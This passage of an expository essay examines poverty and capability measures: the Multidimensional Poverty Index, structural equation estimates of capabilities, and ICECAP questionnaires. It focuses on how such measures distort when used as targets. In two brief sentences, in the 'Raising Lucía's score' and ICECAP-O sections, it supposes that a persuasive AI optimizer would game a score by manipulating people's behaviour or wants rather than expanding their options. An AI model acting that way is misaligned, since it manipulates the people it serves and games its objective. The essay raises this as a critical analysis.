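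The deprivation cutoffs cause a similar problem within each indicator. Cutting the walk to a well from two hours to 40 minutes doesn't improve the agency's score, and neither does raising the schooling of a household's most educated member from one year to five. If a household has four undernourished children and three recover, it still counts as deprived in nutrition. By contrast, a household stops counting as deprived in years of schooling once a single member has completed six years, however little schooling the others have.

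Household data can hide the condition of individuals. Oxford University's *Nearly half of young children in developing countries are undernourished, multidimensionally poor* (2026) describes an OPHI study which found that 252 million of the 518 million children under five in 97 countries were undernourished, living in poor households, or both. An agency working only from the MPI would have no reason to help undernourished children whose households the index doesn't count as poor.

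Under the index's weights, a connection to the electricity grid and a second-hand bicycle can each lower a person's deprivation score by exactly 1/18. For people who will remain poor whatever the agency does this year, the agency would therefore buy whichever was cheaper.

Alkire and Foster recommend checking whether results hold at other poverty cutoffs. In their American data, Hispanic adults had the highest *M*0, followed by African-American adults and then white adults, at every possible cutoff from one deprivation to four. This is good evidence that the ranking is sound, but it doesn't help with the incentives. If the cutoff were 5/18, the agency would simply give the stove to Tara before Rosa.

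### Repairs and what they cost

The jump at the poverty cutoff is fairly easy to remove. The table shows how much one stove reduces five measures, depending on who receives it. "No cutoff" means anyone with any deprivation counts as poor, and "squared scores" means the measure averages the squares of the deprivation scores, so the worst-off count for more.

| Measure | Rosa (6/18) | Samuel (15/18) | Tara (5/18) |
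|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| *M*0 | 0.083 | 0.014 | 0 |
| *M*0, no cutoff | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Squared scores, cutoff at one third | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Squared scores, no cutoff | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

*M*0 is already a better target than *H*, under which helping Samuel counts only if it lifts him out of poverty. Dropping the cutoff makes the three stoves count equally. Squaring the scores puts Samuel first only if the cutoff is also dropped.

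Neither change needs new data, but both make the measure less clear. Without a cutoff, all four people in the example count as poor, including Victor, whose only deprivation is a child out of school. Once the scores are squared, the effect of a stove depends on what else its owner lacks, so the measure no longer splits neatly into a contribution from each indicator.

Rewarding progress that falls short of a deprivation cutoff requires better data. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, gives two variants of the method that reward such progress. Both use a household's shortfall from the cutoff, divided by the cutoff. If the cutoff is six years of schooling and the household's best-educated member has two, the shortfall is 4/6 of the cutoff.

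- *M*1 = *H* × *A* × *G*, where *G* is the average gap across the deprivations of the poor. Each extra year of schooling up to the sixth then earns the same credit.
- *M*2 = *H* × *A* × *S*, where *S* is the average squared gap. The first year of schooling now reduces the squared gap by 11/36 and the sixth by only 1/36, so an agency would start with households that have had no schooling at all.

These variants make sense only if every indicator has a scale with a true zero and equal units. Years of schooling and minutes to a well qualify, but types of toilet and the death of a child do not. Both variants also keep the poverty cutoff, so the measure still jumps when somebody crosses it.

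No variant of the formula settles what the weights should be. Ravallion (2011) argued in *On multidimensional indices of poverty* that weights should be consistent, as far as possible, with poor people's own well-informed choices. That would be an improvement, but someone would have to collect data on those choices, and a family's choice between a bicycle and a grid connection may depend on what is available in its village.

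### One index or a dashboard

Martin Ravallion, whose objections to the HDI appeared in the previous section, was also an early critic of the MPI. In *Guest Blog*, Ravallion (2010) observed that under its weights a child's death counts the same as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost nothing on the assets list combined. This is correct, because three indicators weighted 1/18 each add up to one weighted 1/6. He didn't object to making such judgements, which policy sometimes requires, but he wanted people to make them openly, for a particular country and purpose, and not inside an index.

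He also objected to the method's need for all the indicators for the same household, which means they must come from one survey, even where other surveys have better figures on nutrition or schooling. He preferred a set of separate indicators, now called a dashboard, that each use the best source available.

Alkire and Foster argue for a single measure on the grounds that a dashboard doesn't show who is deprived in what. Two towns of four people each have identical dashboards if, in both, one person in four is deprived in each of nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance. But each person in the first town may have one deprivation, while one person in the second has all four. *M*0 is then zero in the first town and 0.167 in the second. Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, applied a dashboard and the MPI to the same ten indicators in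 101 countries to show this kind of difference.

Alkire and Foster agree that the weights are value judgements and say they should be open to public debate. Anyone who dislikes the weights can look at the breakdown by indicator, which is close to a dashboard, although it leaves out the deprivations of people who aren't poor.

When the aim is to describe poverty, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and it is easy enough to publish both kinds of measure. The World Bank, where Ravallion worked at the time, now has its own composite. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the composite's three dimensions as income, education and basic infrastructure.

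Ravallion's objection becomes stronger when the measure is a target, because an agency really would trade a child's life against floors, stoves and radios at the stated rate. But a dashboard would not protect Samuel. An agency with ten separate targets could meet all of them by helping people with one deprivation each, who are probably easier to reach, and the dashboard would not show that it had passed him over. It seems best to keep the linked household data that Alkire and Foster insist on, but not to let anyone maximize a single sum of it.

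### Mexico's budget formula

Mexico uses a measure of this family to distribute public money. In May 2009, Alkire and Foster (2009) told Coneval, the council then responsible for measuring poverty in Mexico, that *M*0 was "a natural pick" because it works with ordinal data and can be broken down by dimension. The official measure Mexico adopted later that year combines income with six social deprivations, including in schooling, health care and food. People are in extreme poverty if their income is too low to buy a basic basket of food and they have at least three of the six deprivations.

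A 2013 amendment to the country's Fiscal Coordination Law applied the measure to a federal fund for local infrastructure, such as water pipes and drains. Each state keeps what it received in 2013, and a formula divides the growth in the fund since then. The formula allocates 80 per cent of that growth according to the number of people in extreme poverty in each state, multiplied by their average number of deprivations. This product is an unscaled version of *M*0. The other 20 per cent rewards states for reducing the number of people in extreme poverty.

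The larger part sends money to where deprivation is greatest, but a state that reduces deprivation loses some of its share. The smaller part offsets this, but it counts people and ignores how many deprivations they have. A state therefore gains if connecting a home to the water supply takes the family from three deprivations to two, but not if it takes them from five to four. State governments would at least find it hard to fake such progress, since the national statistics office runs the survey.

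It is hard to tell what the formula has achieved because it came into force in every state at once, leaving none for comparison. Mexico's official poverty rate fell from 41.9 per cent in 2018 to 29.6 per cent in 2024, but rising wages were a large part of the reason. Over the same period, the share of Mexicans without access to health services rose from 16.2 to 34.2 per cent, after the government closed a public insurance scheme. People count as poor in the official statistics only if their income is low, so a worker whose pay rose above the income line was no longer counted as poor, even if her family had lost its health cover.

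## Inferring capabilities from what people do: Bolivian children and a simulated society

The HDI and the MPI record outcomes. Some economists have tried to estimate the options behind those outcomes by treating capability as a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from others that can. Psychologists have long measured intelligence this way. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a common cause. Similarly, if children who can read are also further ahead at school for their age, an economist may infer that both reflect a wider opportunity to learn.

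### From signs to a score

The basic model has two equations.

- *y* = *λη* + *ζ*. An observed functioning *y*, such as reading, depends on the unseen capability *η* and an error *ζ*. The loading *λ* is the average change in *y* when capability rises by one unit. Each functioning has its own loading and error.
- *η* = *γx* + *ε*. Capability depends on observed causes *x*, such as the number of schools nearby, and on an unexplained part *ε*.

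The first equation alone is factor analysis. Statisticians call the two equations together a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". A structural equation model can also let several capabilities affect one another. The Geneva economist Jaya Krishnakumar argued for this extension in *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities*, because some causes of human development are also results of it.

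Researchers can estimate *λ* without observing *η* by using the correlations between indicators. If capability is the only thing that two indicators have in common, and all the variables are in standard deviations, the correlation between the indicators equals the product of their loadings. If three indicators have correlations of 0.42 (first and second), 0.48 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third), their loadings must be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, or the same numbers with all the signs reversed.

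The next step is to give each person a score. Take an invented girl called Lucía, and suppose the estimated equations are:

- capability = 0.1 × her mother's years of schooling + an unexplained part with variance 0.5
- each school result = capability − 0.5 if she has a job + an error with variance 1

Lucía's mother had five years of schooling, so the predicted capability is 0.5. Lucía has no job, and her results in reading, arithmetic and progress through the grades are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The score is an average in which each piece of evidence has a weight of one divided by its variance. The prediction therefore has a weight of 2 and each result a weight of 1:

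score = (2 × 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) / 5 = 1.1

If Lucía had a job and the same results, the calculation would add 0.5 to each result, and her score would be 1.4. The reasoning is that a child who does equally well with less time to study probably has better opportunities.

### Five thousand Bolivian schoolchildren

Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating basic capabilities*, applied a model of this kind to 5,313 Bolivian children aged 7 to 14, using a 2002 national household survey. They estimated two capabilities, knowledge ("being able to be educated") and living conditions ("being able to be adequately sheltered"), using three indicators for each.

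The knowledge indicators were literacy, level of education and schooling for age. Schooling for age is the number of school years completed divided by the number of years since age six, the usual starting age, so a ten-year-old who has completed three years scores 3/4. The indicators for living conditions were the quality of the building, crowding and basic services. For a yes-or-no indicator such as literacy, the model assumes an underlying continuous variable and a threshold above which a child counts as literate.

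Their equations, slightly rearranged, are:

- *η* = *Aη* + *Bx* + *ε*, where *η* now contains both capabilities and *A* holds the effect of each on the other.
- *y* = *Λη* + *Δw* + *ζ*, where *w* contains characteristics of the child and household, such as age, having a job and the number of siblings.

The table gives the main coefficients from the first equation, in standard deviations. A dash means that the authors reported no coefficient.

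| | Knowledge | Living conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The other capability | 0.075 | 0.129 |
| Mother's education | 0.171 | 0.134 |
| Father's education | – | 0.160 |
| Living in a main city | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| Use of medical services | 0.023 | – |
| Number of schools in the municipality | 0.200 | – |
| Number of classrooms in the municipality | −0.273 | – |
| Household spending per head | – | 0.457 |
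| Share of variation explained | 6.5% | 44.1% |

The loadings were all similar, between 0.60 and 0.66 for knowledge and between 0.53 and 0.55 for living conditions. At a given level of capability, children did better on the knowledge indicators if more of their siblings were at school, and worse if they were indigenous or lived in a household headed by a man.

The results for living conditions are plausible, since richer households have better housing. The results for knowledge are weaker. Krishnakumar and Ballon name mother's education as the strongest influence, but the coefficients for schools and classrooms are larger. They disregard the negative effect of classrooms because it is practically zero per classroom, but it is the largest effect in the column when expressed in standard deviations. Municipalities with more schools also have more classrooms, so the model probably cannot separate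 the two effects well.

The observed causes explain only 6.5 per cent of the variation in knowledge. Krishnakumar and Ballon attribute this mainly to literacy and level of education varying too little among these children. The sample probably contributed, because it includes only children enrolled in primary school. It leaves out children with no school within reach, who presumably have the least opportunity to learn.

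The model reproduces the correlations in the data reasonably well, but it would fit them equally well if we renamed the knowledge variable "the family's enthusiasm for schooling", because the fit doesn't depend on the variable's name.

### Where the variables go

Krishnakumar and Ballon's most interesting suggestion is that people may not be making full use of their opportunities in places that rank higher in capability than in achievement. Potosí, a poor highland department, ranks last of Bolivia's nine departments in educational achievement but fifth in estimated knowledge capability.

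Part of the gap comes from how the paper numbers ties. Three departments, including Potosí, share fifth place for capability, and the paper ranks the last two sixth. The usual method would count the three as filling places five to seven. Beni, which the paper ranks eighth for achievement and sixth for capability, is near the bottom on both.

The rest depends on which variables Krishnakumar and Ballon put in which equation. They treat the supply of schools as a cause of capability, and being indigenous or having a job as something that affects what a child achieves with a given capability. Suppose a Quechua-speaking girl falls behind because her teacher speaks only Spanish. The model treats her capability as intact and her use of it as poor. On Sen's definition, her capability set is smaller, because conversion factors help determine the set, as they did for the person with the parasite. Most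 people in Potosí are indigenous, so where the model includes this variable may account for some of the department's unused opportunity.

Mother's education has the opposite problem. It appears among the causes of capability partly as a proxy for how much society values education, which seems closer to a taste than to an option.

### A society in which the answer is known

Nobody can check a Bolivian child's score against her true capability set. In *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez (2016) therefore simulated a society where the true sets were known. They gave individuals different characteristics, behaviour and capability sets, let them make decisions, and ran a MIMIC model on the resulting data. The rules that generated the behaviour were separate from the model's equations, so the data were not built to fit the model.

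They concluded that such models "can coherently estimate the true capabilities". Predicted capability alone (0.5 for Lucía) was more accurate than the usual scores, which combine it with observed functionings (1.1 for Lucía). This is surprising because the usual score uses more information. One likely reason is that functionings also reflect what people want. If the simulated people differed a lot in their tastes, adding their behaviour to the prediction would have made the estimate worse.

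The finding is hard to apply to Bolivia, where the observed causes explained little of the variation in knowledge. Predictions based on those causes would give most of the children nearly the same score.

Chávez-Juárez and Krishnakumar later released a simulated society of this kind in *CapMod*, with 25 datasets on which anyone can test an estimator. The society resembles Mexico's economy, and its functionings follow capabilities fairly closely, so even a plain average of functionings could estimate capabilities well. The same average could fail badly in a society where many people cannot use the options they have. A simulation can show that an estimator works when tastes and options are related in a particular way, but it cannot show whether they are related that way in Potosí.

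### Two villages with the same attendance

The difficulty is identification, which is the question of whether any amount of the available kind of data could determine a quantity's value. Two invented villages, each with 100 teenage girls, illustrate the difficulty.

| | Alta | Baja |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who could attend secondary school | 40 | 100 |
| Girls who would attend if they could | 100 | 40 |
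| Girls who attend | 40 | 40 |

Attendance is the same in both villages, but 60 girls in Alta cannot get to a school, while 60 in Baja would prefer to do something else. If access and interest are unrelated, any two percentages that multiply to 40 per cent fit the data equally well, such as 80 per cent access and 50 per cent interest. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, derives the more general result that choices reveal only the number of options of each type multiplied by their typical appeal. If job seekers divide evenly between two regions, the regions may be alike, or one may have twice as many jobs but with each typically half as attractive.

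A structural equation model can distinguish between the villages only through its observed causes, so girls in Alta and Baja with the same results and the same recorded circumstances get the same scores. In its usual form, the model also assumes that the errors in different indicators are unrelated. Enthusiasm for school violates this assumption because it would improve both a child's reading and her progress through the grades, and the model would count that shared improvement as capability.

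To tell the villages apart, a researcher needs something that affects access but not interest, and distance from the school might do. Suppose that in each village 40 girls live near the school and 60 live far away. In Alta, all 40 nearby girls attend and none of the distant girls do. In Baja, 16 of the nearby girls and 24 of the distant girls attend. If every nearby girl is able to attend, and distant girls are equally interested, then attendance among nearby girls measures interest, which is 100 per cent in Alta and 40 per cent in Baja. Dividing the distant girls' attendance rate by the nearby girls' rate gives the share of distant girls with access, which is zero in Alta and 100 per cent in Baja.

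But families who care about education may have moved to be near the school. In that case, all the girls in Alta might have access and the 60 who live far away might not be interested, yet the attendance figures would be the same.

Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018), in *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, make this kind of assumption openly. They studied how freely Italian women can move about, using a 2006 survey that recorded eight activities such as driving, shopping and going out in the evening. Their model represents tastes and options separately:

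*Q*(*j*) = Σ *P*(*j* | *C*) × *r*(*C*)

Here *Q*(*j*) is the probability of observing a woman with functioning *j*, such as doing three activities. The sum runs over all possible capability sets *C*, *r*(*C*) is the probability that her set is *C*, and *P*(*j* | *C*) is the probability that she would choose *j* from it. One list of variables determines *P* and another determines *r*. The model estimates that 23 to 25 per cent of the women are restricted in some way. It predicts that 15 to 17 per cent of all women would do more if nobody were restricted, so about a third of the restricted women would probably not do more even then.

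The estimates depend on the two lists. Andreassen and Di Tommaso count having a job among the influences on options, since working requires some freedom of movement, but acknowledge that one could argue it changes what women want. They also checked how sensitive the results were to such choices. If one woman stays at home by choice and another because her husband forbids her to leave, both get the same estimate unless their recorded characteristics differ.

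Work on consumer choice confirms how much the assumptions matter. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, proved that every model in a broad class where people choose from limited sets of options has a counterpart in which they choose from the full set and behave identically. The counterpart gives each missing option a value so low that the person would never pick it. In Alta, the choices of girls without a school would equally fit a model in which they have one and dislike it. The result assumes that the limited sets don't change with prices and incomes. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) lists the usual solutions as strong assumptions about distributions, restrictions on behaviour, or data on the same choices under different conditions. Weaker assumptions generally give a range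 of possible answers.

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Bhattacharya and Martin also show that economists can calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change, such as Britain's 20 per cent tax on private-school fees, without knowing which schools each family considered. But that calculation takes a family's options as given, and a capability measure is meant to identify them.

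### Bayesian estimates and newer data

*A Bayesian framework for estimating human capabilities* (Henderson and Follett, 2020) uses stochastic frontier analysis, which economists developed to measure the efficiency of firms. It estimates the most that anyone could produce with given inputs and treats shortfalls from this frontier as inefficiency, after allowing for random error. If the inputs are a person's resources and the output is a functioning, the frontier can stand for capability. People can do less than they are able to, like the person who is fasting, but they can't do more. Frontier analysis fits this better than factor analysis, in which errors go both ways and people routinely achieve more than their capability implies.

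A Bayesian estimate of a person's capability is a probability distribution, so it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. This helps anyone deciding how far to trust a score, but the uncertainty is correct only if the model is. The model estimates the frontier from what comparable people have achieved. If every woman in a district chooses to stay at home, the estimates will make it look as though none of them could leave. If one poor family sends a daughter to university with help from an uncle whom the survey missed, the estimate may rise for every family with the same recorded resources.

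*Targeting social safety net programs on human capabilities*, a later paper by Henderson and Follett, used a more flexible Bayesian method to choose who should receive aid. The method combines many small decision trees and needs no formula fixed in advance. With data from a field experiment in Indonesia, it picked very different beneficiaries from those chosen by income tests or by local communities. Henderson and Follett describe this group as "arguably more disadvantaged", a claim that remains uncertain because nobody knows the households' true capabilities.

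Two studies from 2026 aim at better data. *Operationalizing Sen's capability approach using Bayesian item response theory* (Beadle, Kansiime and Jantsch, 2026) keeps the latent variable but replaces achievements with people's answers about the opportunities they think they have. Item response theory comes from exam scoring and estimates how likely a person at each level of capability is to give each answer. Among the four Southeast European countries in the study, Kosovo had the highest overall capability but scored relatively low on the environment. Asking about opportunities deals with the fasting example directly, though people who have never had many options may not notice what they lack.

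Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026), in *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, estimate the value of the option not taken. They followed older people in Japan over time and compared the well-being associated with going out and with staying at home, adjusting for fixed differences between individuals. They interpret the gap as a measure of unfreedom. This comparison relies on people who sometimes go out and sometimes don't, so it provides little information about people who never leave the house, who may be the least free. The ranking of social groups also changed with the rule for combining individuals into a group score.

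### Raising Lucía's score

Suppose a school agency's budget depends on Lucía's score. The table shows how several changes would affect her score, with the model's coefficients held fixed.

| Change | Effect on her score | Effect on her options |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching raises her reading result by 1 without improving her reading | +0.2 | none |
| A campaign makes her keener on school, and all three results rise by 1 | +0.6 | none |
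| An official records her mother's schooling as ten years, not five | +0.2 | none |
| An official wrongly records that she has a job | +0.3 | none |
| A technical college opens that she could attend but won't | 0 | one more |

The campaign may well be good for Lucía, but the agency would get the same reward for threatening her parents with a fine, which would leave her with less choice than before. In both cases, the estimator attributes the change in her behaviour to capability. For an AI system that was good at persuasion, changing behaviour directly would be much cheaper than building schools, and the system would have no reason to open the college.

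The Bolivian scores have further weaknesses as targets. Promoting every child to the next grade each year, whatever they had learned, would improve two of the three knowledge indicators. Krishnakumar and Ballon also rescale each capability so that the lowest-scoring child in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which they point out doesn't allow comparisons over time. If the best-housed families left the country and the highest remaining score was half the old maximum, everyone else's housing score would double even if no house changed.

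The scores are also only ordinal, like the types of toilet in the MPI, so an agency told to maximize their average would rely on meaningless differences between scores. Suppose it can raise one child from 0.10 to 0.30 or another from 0.40 to 0.65. The average score rises more if it helps the second child. Taking the square root of every score leaves the ranking of the children unchanged, but the average of the square roots rises more if the agency helps the first.

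Using only the predicted part of the score, which did better in the simulation, would remove the reward for coaching and persuasion. The agency would then work on the causes, some of which are real opportunities. But it could also split one school into two on paper, or close classrooms, which the Bolivian coefficients imply would raise knowledge.

Persuasion should not affect evidence from very large subsidies. Bhattacharya and Martin note that if a subsidy is large enough that almost everyone who has an option prefers it, the share of people who take it shows how many have it. An enormous scholarship would bring all 100 girls in Baja to school but only 40 in Alta, however keen or reluctant they were beforehand. A government could run such a test on a small random sample, but would have to ensure that the money did not create the access being measured, for example by paying for a room near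 the school. The test also suits only some capabilities, since a person who joins a political party for money is hardly exercising political freedom.

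## Asking people what they are able to do: the ICECAP questionnaires in health spending

Estimating people's options from their behaviour requires strong assumptions about what they want. Some health economists have instead asked people directly what they are able to do. The ICECAP measures are among the best-tested questionnaires of this kind. Joanna Coast and other economists in Britain developed them for deciding how to spend public money on health and care.

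Health services usually compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts for less, down to zero for a state as bad as being dead. The health score often comes from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a wheelchair, which may make an older person much more independent without improving their health. ICECAP is meant to pick up benefits like this.

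### Five questions and their values

The version for adults, ICECAP-A, has one question on each of five attributes. Researchers chose the attributes after interviewing members of the British public about what mattered in their lives. Each question has four possible answers, which for attachment run from being able to have "a lot of love, friendship and support" (level 4) through "quite a lot" and "a little" to none (level 1). The table gives the value of each answer.

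| Attribute | Being able to | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | feel settled and secure | 0.2221 | 0.1915 | 0.1013 | −0.0008 |
| Attachment | have love, friendship and support | 0.2276 | 0.1890 | 0.0964 | −0.0239 |
| Autonomy | be independent | 0.1881 | 0.1560 | 0.0836 | 0.0063 |
| Achievement | achieve and progress | 0.1811 | 0.1588 | 0.0909 | 0.0210 |
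| Enjoyment | have enjoyment and pleasure | 0.1811 | 0.1540 | 0.0693 | −0.0026 |

A person's score is the sum of five values. Someone at level 4 on everything scores 1 (full capability), and someone at level 1 on everything scores 0 (no capability).

Flynn and colleagues obtained the values using best–worst scaling. Interviewers showed each of 413 British adults 16 imaginary situations, out of the 1,024 that the questionnaire can describe. One situation might combine complete independence with very little friendship. Respondents picked the best and worst thing about each situation. They chose a lot of love, friendship and support as the best thing in about 56 per cent of the situations that included it, and having none as the worst in about 61 per cent. They chose the top level of achievement as the best thing only 22 per cent of the time. A statistical model then turned these frequencies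 into values, allowing for differences in how consistently people chose.

Steps near the bottom generally add more to the score than steps near the top. Going from no friendship to a little adds 0.120, while going from quite a lot to a lot adds 0.039.

Because the score is a sum, a gain on one attribute can always make up for a loss on another. Suppose a man lives alone, independent in many things but with no friendship or support. If he moves to a care home where he has quite a lot of company and no independence, his score rises by 0.063. The model divided respondents into 216 people who cared most about attachment and 197 who cared most about stability, followed closely by autonomy. The move is a large gain by the first group's estimates and a slight loss by the second's, though that loss is too small to be sure of. The published values average the two groups, so an agency maximizing ICECAP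 scores would favor the move for both. The score would also be the same if his family had forced him to go.

Zero on this scale means no capability, not death. The University of Bristol's *Use of ICECAP in decision making* explains that death enters the calculation only through its effect on capability, since the dead have none. But a living person at level 1 on everything also scores zero, so keeping that person alive would add nothing to the total. An extra year of life for someone at level 2 throughout counts for 0.44, only slightly more than raising eleven people from quite a lot of friendship to a lot for a year. Flynn and colleagues chose these anchors knowing that they would not produce a QALY, and they do not support using the total to weigh longer lives against better ones.

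### Full capability or enough of it

Multiplying the score by time gives years of full capability. *Applying the Capability Approach in Health Economic Evaluations* (Mitchell, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) compares two imaginary treatments. Each costs 1 million dollars for 100 patients and has effects that last a year.

- Treatment A is an effective medicine for a mild condition. It raises autonomy by one level in every patient, of whom 20 start at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 40 at level 3.
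- Treatment B does less for health but means fewer hospital visits and stays. It raises attachment by one level in every patient, of whom 40 start at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 20 at level 3.

The example assumes that A produces 10 QALYs and B only 5. The table of values gives the years of full capability:

A: 20 × 0.0773 + 40 × 0.0724 + 40 × 0.0321 = 5.7

B: 40 × 0.1203 + 40 × 0.0926 + 20 × 0.0386 = 9.3

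An agency that maximizes health would buy A, and one that maximizes capability would buy B.

Mitchell and colleagues would rather ensure that everyone has enough. *Assessing sufficient capability* (2015) introduced their alternative, years of sufficient capability, which borrows from Alkire and Foster's poverty measures. If "enough" means level 3 on every attribute, level 4 counts the same as level 3, and scores are divided by 0.8493 so that a person at level 3 throughout scores 1. Treatment A then produces 5.2 years and B produces 10.0. With the threshold at level 2, A produces 3.5 and B produces 10.9.

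B wins under both capability rules, but cases where they disagree are easy to find. Suppose a council can afford one of two services. A course would raise stability and attachment from level 3 to level 4 for a year for 100 people who are already doing fairly well. A befriending scheme would take 50 isolated people from no friendship to a little. Under the full-capability rule, the course wins, with 6.9 years of full capability to the scheme's 6.0. Under the sufficiency rule, with the threshold at level 3, the scheme wins because it produces 7.1 years and the course produces none. The rules disagree because the full-capability rule counts gains near the top, so many small ones can outweigh fewer large gains at the bottom, while the sufficiency rule ignores them.

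As a target, this version of sufficiency avoids the worst incentive in the Multidimensional Poverty Index. It has no overall poverty cutoff, so an agency gets credit for helping someone who will still fall short afterwards. On every attribute except enjoyment, the agency also gets more credit for moving someone from level 1 to level 2 than from level 2 to level 3. But losses above the threshold are ignored, so reducing a million people from complete independence to independence "in many things" would not count as a loss. The results also depend heavily on where the threshold is set, which Mitchell and colleagues leave to further research, perhaps through discussions with the public.

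### When the measures disagree

*Maximising health or sufficient capability in economic evaluation?* (2016) applied all three measures to a pilot trial comparing two psychological treatments for drug addiction with usual care. It concluded that changing the measure and the decision rule could reverse the treatment recommendation. A pilot trial is too small to establish which treatment works, so this finding is only about the evaluation method.

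*An exploratory randomised trial investigating feasibility, potential impact and cost effectiveness* (2024) tested link workers, who help patients find local support, among people with several long-term conditions in deprived urban areas of Ireland. The service cost about 1,195 euros more per patient than usual care. On the EQ-5D, patients with a link worker did worse by 0.004, so the service cost more and achieved less, and a price per QALY would have been meaningless. On ICECAP-A, they did better by 0.015, which gave the service a 28 per cent chance of being worth the money at 45,000 euros for each unit of benefit. Switching from the EQ-5D to ICECAP-A would therefore change the verdict from a clear rejection to a probable one, though both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

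QALY and capability results often differ, but far from always. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions*, a literature review, found ten evaluations that used a capability questionnaire. QALYs and capability moved almost identically in four of them and in opposite directions in two. None of the ten used capability as the main outcome. More recently, Band, Kinsella and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, tested a programme that helped lonely people take up local activities and found no meaningful difference in QALYs, years of full capability or years of sufficient capability.

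Official bodies accept ICECAP mainly as a supplement. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to fund, recommends capability measures for evaluations of social care. Dutch guidelines suggest ICECAP for long-term care, which often aims to improve people's lives more than their health. QALYs remain the standard measure for medical treatments, and there is no agreed price for a year of full capability. There is also little guidance on what to do when the two measures disagree, which is the only time having both would change a decision.

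### What people hear in the word "can"

An ICECAP answer is useful as evidence of capability only if people report what they could do, not just what they do. In *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) asked 34 people to think aloud while filling in ICECAP-A and the EQ-5D. Four raters found errors in 3.5 per cent of the ICECAP answers and 5.9 per cent of the EQ-5D answers, but people struggled more often with ICECAP before reaching a suitable answer (5.9 against 1.5 per cent).

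Several participants drew Sen's distinction between capability and functioning. One said she could have plenty of friendship but was "a bit picky and choosy" about company. Others were confused, including a man who wondered whether "can have" love meant that he was worthy of it, and then reported how much he had. Al-Janabi and colleagues acknowledge that many participants read the questions in terms of functioning, so the low error rate probably understates how often participants misunderstood the questions.

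Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, surveyed 943 people about both their capability and their functioning. The answers were the same in 86 per cent of cases. Capability was higher in 12 per cent and, illogically, functioning was higher in 2 per cent. About a third of people reported more capability than functioning on at least one attribute, most often achievement.

The 86 per cent is hard to interpret. Perhaps most people who can have love and enjoyment do have them, much as most people who can live longer do. Or perhaps respondents gave the same answer twice because they saw no difference between the questions. People in poorer health were more likely to report that they could do more than they did, but illness seems unlikely to give people more freedom to choose. Some may have been describing what they could do if they were well, in which case their answers overstate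 the options they have now.

Some of the people whose care depends on such evaluations find the wording even harder. In *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia* (2026), 23 people with dementia made errors on 13.7 to 18.3 per cent of the items in two capability questionnaires, against 5.1 to 8.4 per cent in two that focused on health. Participants had trouble with abstract ideas such as dignity and with telling capability from functioning, but rarely with memory.

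Even perfect answers would not describe a capability set, because the questionnaire covers one attribute at a time and options can exclude each other, as they did for the woman with the rice and the bicycle. A person who could have either a demanding career or a close family life, but not both, might truthfully tick level 4 for both achievement and attachment. The literature review describes a published critique along these lines and argues that it wrongly assumes every capability has to be traded against the others. That reply is fair for many pairs of capabilities but not all, and the score does not show which pairs have to be traded off.

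### Adaptation to hardship

Sen worried that people can become content with very little. Economists call this adaptation, and it could make capability questionnaires least accurate for the people who most need help.

ICECAP's values come from the general public, which gives it partial protection: a patient's low expectations can affect which box she ticks, but not the value assigned to that box. In the think-aloud study, older people tended to reinterpret "achievement" as being about health, hobbies or family instead of work, but Al-Janabi and colleagues did not find that they lowered their standards, which is mildly reassuring. The clearer cases of lowered standards came from the health questionnaire. A 77-year-old man who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with mobility because he felt he was doing well for his age.

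But only four of the 34 participants rated their health at 50 or less out of 100, so the study provides little evidence about people who have lived with severe hardship for years. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* surveyed 418 people and found the expected differences by health and socioeconomic group, but none between more and less deprived neighbourhoods. Adaptation would explain that if people compare themselves with their neighbours, but so would the mix of people within each neighbourhood.

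In ICECAP-O, the version for older people, the top answer for attachment is "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want", as quoted in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*. A lonely widower can reach that level by making friends or by no longer wanting any. An optimizer that talked to him every day might more easily bring about the second. ICECAP-A uses the phrase "a lot" of love instead, which removes the explicit reference to wants, though he still decides what counts as a lot.

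### Answers that steer money

Respondents have had little reason to exaggerate so far. Flynn and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had tried to game the best–worst task, but nobody stood to gain from doing so. In a randomized trial, one patient's answers barely affect the average, and exaggeration cancels out if it is equally common in both groups. But it may be more common among patients with a link worker, who know which group they are in and may want the service to continue. If one in six of them ticked "quite a lot" of friendship instead of "a little" out of gratitude, that would produce the whole gain of 0.015 in the Irish trial.

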